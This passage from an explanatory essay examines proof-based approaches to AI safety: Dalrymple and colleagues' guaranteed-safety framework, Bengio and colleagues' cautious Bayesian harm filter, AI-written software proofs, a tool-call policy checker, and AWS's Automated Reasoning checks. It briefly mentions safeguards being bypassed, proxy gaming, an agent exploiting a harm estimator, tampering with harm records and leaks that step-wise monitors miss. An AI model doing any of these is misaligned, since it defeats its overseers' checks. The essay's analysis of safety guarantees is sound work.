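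Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a very capable system, especially when people are trying to make it fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite bridge collapses. About 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers had developed a better theory. Materials and inspections have also improved since the 1870s, so better theory probably explains only part of the decline.

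The proposal covers a wide range of methods, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank by how much safety each would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
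| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties | A formal account of everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests that would eventually cover every input | A proven limit on the chance of failure |

A language model that judges answers against written guidelines belongs in the first column. Nazeri and colleagues used a specification from the second column, a list of forbidden words.

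A safety proof can still be useful if the world model is imperfect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. People's behaviour is very hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things a person might do and proving safety for each. This could work for a car that must stop whether or not a pedestrian steps into the road. For a chatbot, the list would have to include readers who misuse or misunderstand an answer, and hardly any useful answer is safe with every such reader.

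Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" is harmful, but nobody can reliably extract a chatbot's beliefs. An easily measured substitute for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

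They recommend starting with properties that are easier to define, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Some of their other examples are much less precise. For a medical assistant, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. Both are too vague for a verifier to use.

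### Objections and replies

Critics of the programme generally accept that proofs about software work, but doubt that anyone can extend them to physical and social effects. For example, the engineers who verified the landing computer of the Mars rover Perseverance could rule out errors in the design, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, because Mars missions also fail through faulty parts, dust or bad luck.

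A proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of how it affects the human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect theory of biology, the verifier would need detailed measurements of the particular body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest inferring the missing facts from data and allowing for uncertainty.

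Supporters reply that nobody has to simulate everything. Engineers have reliable formal models of beams, circuits and fluids, and they can calculate limits on what a system will do without predicting its exact behaviour. They can also design new systems to be easy to verify. This is a good reply for locks and computer chips, but it is less convincing when the specification covers harm to anything outside the system. A programmer can prove that a program never sends more than ten requests a second, but cannot prove that those requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server. That proof would require a description of every server the program might reach.

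Supporters have a similar answer to the problem of verifying enormous networks. The untrusted AI would write a small program or plan together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple checker would accept or reject the proof. Critics expect such systems to be much less useful than unrestricted ones. The approach also doesn't help with ordinary factual questions. A proof that a bridge opened in 1932 has to start from premises about the bridge, and somebody has to check that those premises are true.

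Even if a proof about a chatbot is valid, a customer who receives it cannot tell whether it describes the system they are using. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that is guaranteed to reveal tampering, which might solve this problem if every provider used it.

One critic and one supporter have bet on a simple case, a mechanical lock. The critic staked $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody will have designed a lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked and made at least three of them. If someone does, experts will have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the locks. Even for a lock, much of the work would be defining "pick" to cover methods nobody has thought of yet.

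In 2024, critics argued that AI would not help much with formal modelling until it was too late. AI has since made proofs much easier to write, but it has helped less with deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling" and the choice of assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research aims, but describes world models with formal guarantees as still difficult to build.

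Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, but a proof based on a doubtful model has the same weakness as the drift bounds that start from an assumed equation, and calling the result "guaranteed" may lead people to forget the assumptions.

### A bound for an unknown world

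If nobody knows which world model is right, a system could consider many of them and be cautious. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what this would guarantee. The system starts with a list of theories about the world, assigns each a probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Before acting, it calculates the chance of harm under every theory that is still plausible and uses the highest figure.

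Suppose a medical assistant is considering whether to recommend a drug, and has three theories about how the drug works:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.08 | 30% |
| C | 0.02 | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 4.3 per cent. A filter that blocked actions above 10 per cent would allow the recommendation. The cautious filter goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the running total, including its own. With α = 0.05, it keeps B, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98. It drops C, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest chance of harm under the theories it keeps is 30 per cent, so it blocks the recommendation.

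The guarantee depends on p, the probability that the system gave to the true theory before it saw any data. The true theory's probability can fall by chance as data come in, but a large fall is unlikely. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ × p, the chance that the filter never drops the true theory is at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is on the list, the highest chance of harm on the list is at least as high as the true one. In the drug example, if the three theories were equally probable at the start, the chance that the filter ever drops the true one is at most 0.05 ÷ (1/3), or 15 per cent.

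The proof doesn't require independent data, so it covers a system whose actions influence what it observes. It does require the true theory to be on the list. If the true theory is missing, p is zero and no value of α gives a guarantee. Bengio and colleagues explain that, for independent data, the probabilities then concentrate on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. As the comparison of whole distributions showed, a theory with a small KL divergence can still have a large error about rare harm.

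Even if the true theory is on the list, a long list makes the bound very cautious. Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires α to be below about one in 100 billion, so the filter must include theories that the data have made extremely improbable. For almost any action, at least one of these theories is likely to predict harm.

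Bengio and colleagues tested the filter in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 theories, one of which is always true. If a reward exceeds a limit, an explosion ends the game. A 95 per cent guarantee would require α to be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005. The filter rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. As α approached 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a filter that averaged over the theories.

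A limit on the risk of each action also allows risk to build up over many actions. Even a filter given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 per cent per action. An agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of harm, would have a 93 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

The filter needs an oracle for harm as well. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts *recorded* harm. If somebody tampers with the records, the data will wrongly favour the theory that predicts recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues show that a sufficiently cautious filter keeps both theories until the records first fail, so it could block an action that would cause the tampering. They leave open how to define harm in ordinary language and how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories. A neural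 network could estimate these probabilities, but the agent might then learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs about software have advanced rapidly, and programmers can often state exactly what a program should do. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years.

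The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

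A large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make a proof impossible. If a program checks before every read that it is still inside a block of memory, it never reads outside that block, whatever the input contains. This argument covers every input under 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The number of possible short texts has only about 400. Nobody knows a comparable rule inside a language model that separates true sentences from false ones.

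The proofs also cover only the properties in their specification. An image-decoding library could satisfy a no-crash property and still turn every photograph upside down. The proofs also assume that the real chip and operating system behave like the models of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

Specifications can cover much more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Google DeepMind prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean. A small program called Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip that the proofs depend on.

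A model can safely hallucinate while writing a proof if a proof checker rejects every invalid attempt, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. This doesn't work for a history essay, because no such checker exists for it.

Researchers can also prove limits on what an AI agent does without proving anything about the network inside it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a verified program that checks each proposed tool call against a written policy before the call runs, taking into account what has happened so far. A policy could forbid any email to an outside address after the agent has opened a confidential file. This would stop a leak that a monitor that checks each step separately would miss, whatever text the model produced. The guarantee still depends on the policy and on trusted inputs, so if somebody forgot to mark the file as confidential, the email would go out.

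### Translating text into logic

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which use proof to check a chatbot's replies against a company's rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the example of a bank that uploads its mortgage policy. A program converts the policy into variables, such as the down payment and the credit score, and formal rules that connect them. It then converts each question and reply into the same variables. A solver, a program that works out the consequences of formal statements, classifies the reply as valid, invalid or "satisfiable", meaning it could be true or false depending on further assumptions.

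Suppose the policy requires a down payment of at least 20 per cent of the purchase price for a conventional mortgage:

conventional and approved → down payment ÷ price ≥ 0.20

If the chatbot approves a conventional mortgage with a down payment of 15 per cent, the solver finds a contradiction and reports the reply as invalid. Because the solver uses logic, it would reach the same result every time.

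The translation is less reliable. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the product as an application of autoformalization, in which a language model converts ordinary text into logic. Suppose the translation wrongly measures the down payment against the loan instead of the price. A customer who pays 50,000 dollars towards a 300,000-dollar house borrows 250,000. The payment is 16.7 per cent of the price but 20 per cent of the loan. The solver would reason correctly from the mistranslated rule and classify an approval as valid, even though it would break the bank's policy.

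Tests may not reveal this mistake. For example, a down payment of 40 per cent of the price passes under both versions of the rule, and one of 5 per cent fails under both. *LEANGUARD* cites research on wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. AWS lets customers inspect the rules, write their own tests and set a minimum confidence for the translation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces a tool that works out how to change a policy so that it passes the customer's tests. Once a customer has used the tool, passing those tests is no longer independent evidence that the translation is right. The bank would need new tests that the tool had not used.

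*Position* (2026) argues that a formal checker is still useful when a language model does the translation, because every step the checker accepts follows logically from its input. If a trained model is the final judge instead, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. For the mortgage chatbot, the bank gets a logical guarantee for the formal statements but only a probabilistic one for the English reply.

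The product also needs precise formal rules and does not suit subjective decisions, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025). It can check whether a reply follows the bank's rule on down payments, but not whether taking on the debt would be wise.

### Questions to ask about a guarantee

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". AWS repeated the 99 per cent figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. "Up to" means that this is the best result, and the wording leaves open which rate AWS measured. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are correct, and a reply passes if the product classifies it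 as valid:

| Possible meaning of "99%" | Consequence for the 1,000 replies |
|---|---|
| 99% of all verdicts are right | 10 verdicts are wrong, so as many as 10 of the 100 wrong replies may pass |
| 99% of correct replies pass | 891 correct replies pass, and so may all 100 wrong ones |
| 99% of the replies that pass are correct | If 500 pass, 5 of them are wrong and 405 correct replies do not pass |

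A program that passed every reply would score above 99 per cent in the second sense. A bank would probably care most about the third sense and how many replies pass.

The same questions apply to any claimed guarantee. For this one, the answers are roughly these:

| Question | Automated Reasoning checks |
|---|---|
| What property does it cover? | Agreement between the formal version of a reply and the formal version of a policy. This is a kind of faithfulness, so a reply that follows an outdated policy still passes. |
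| Which inputs does it cover? | Replies that a program can express in the policy's variables. AWS does not state in its announcement which replies it used to measure the 99 per cent. |
| Whose verdict is the oracle? | The solver's, based on rules that a program extracted from the customer's document and the customer may have corrected. |
| Which assumptions does it need? | The document is right, and both translations preserve its meaning and that of the reply. |
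| Who checked the assumptions? | The solver checks only the logic. The customer has to check the document and the translations. |

A customer should also ask what happens when a reply fails. According to AWS, the product only reports its findings, so the bank's own software has to withhold or rewrite the reply.

The bank can measure what the proof leaves out by having staff check randomly chosen replies that passed. If they check 300 and find no errors, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such replies are wrong. The bank would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the policy or AWS changed the model that does the translation.
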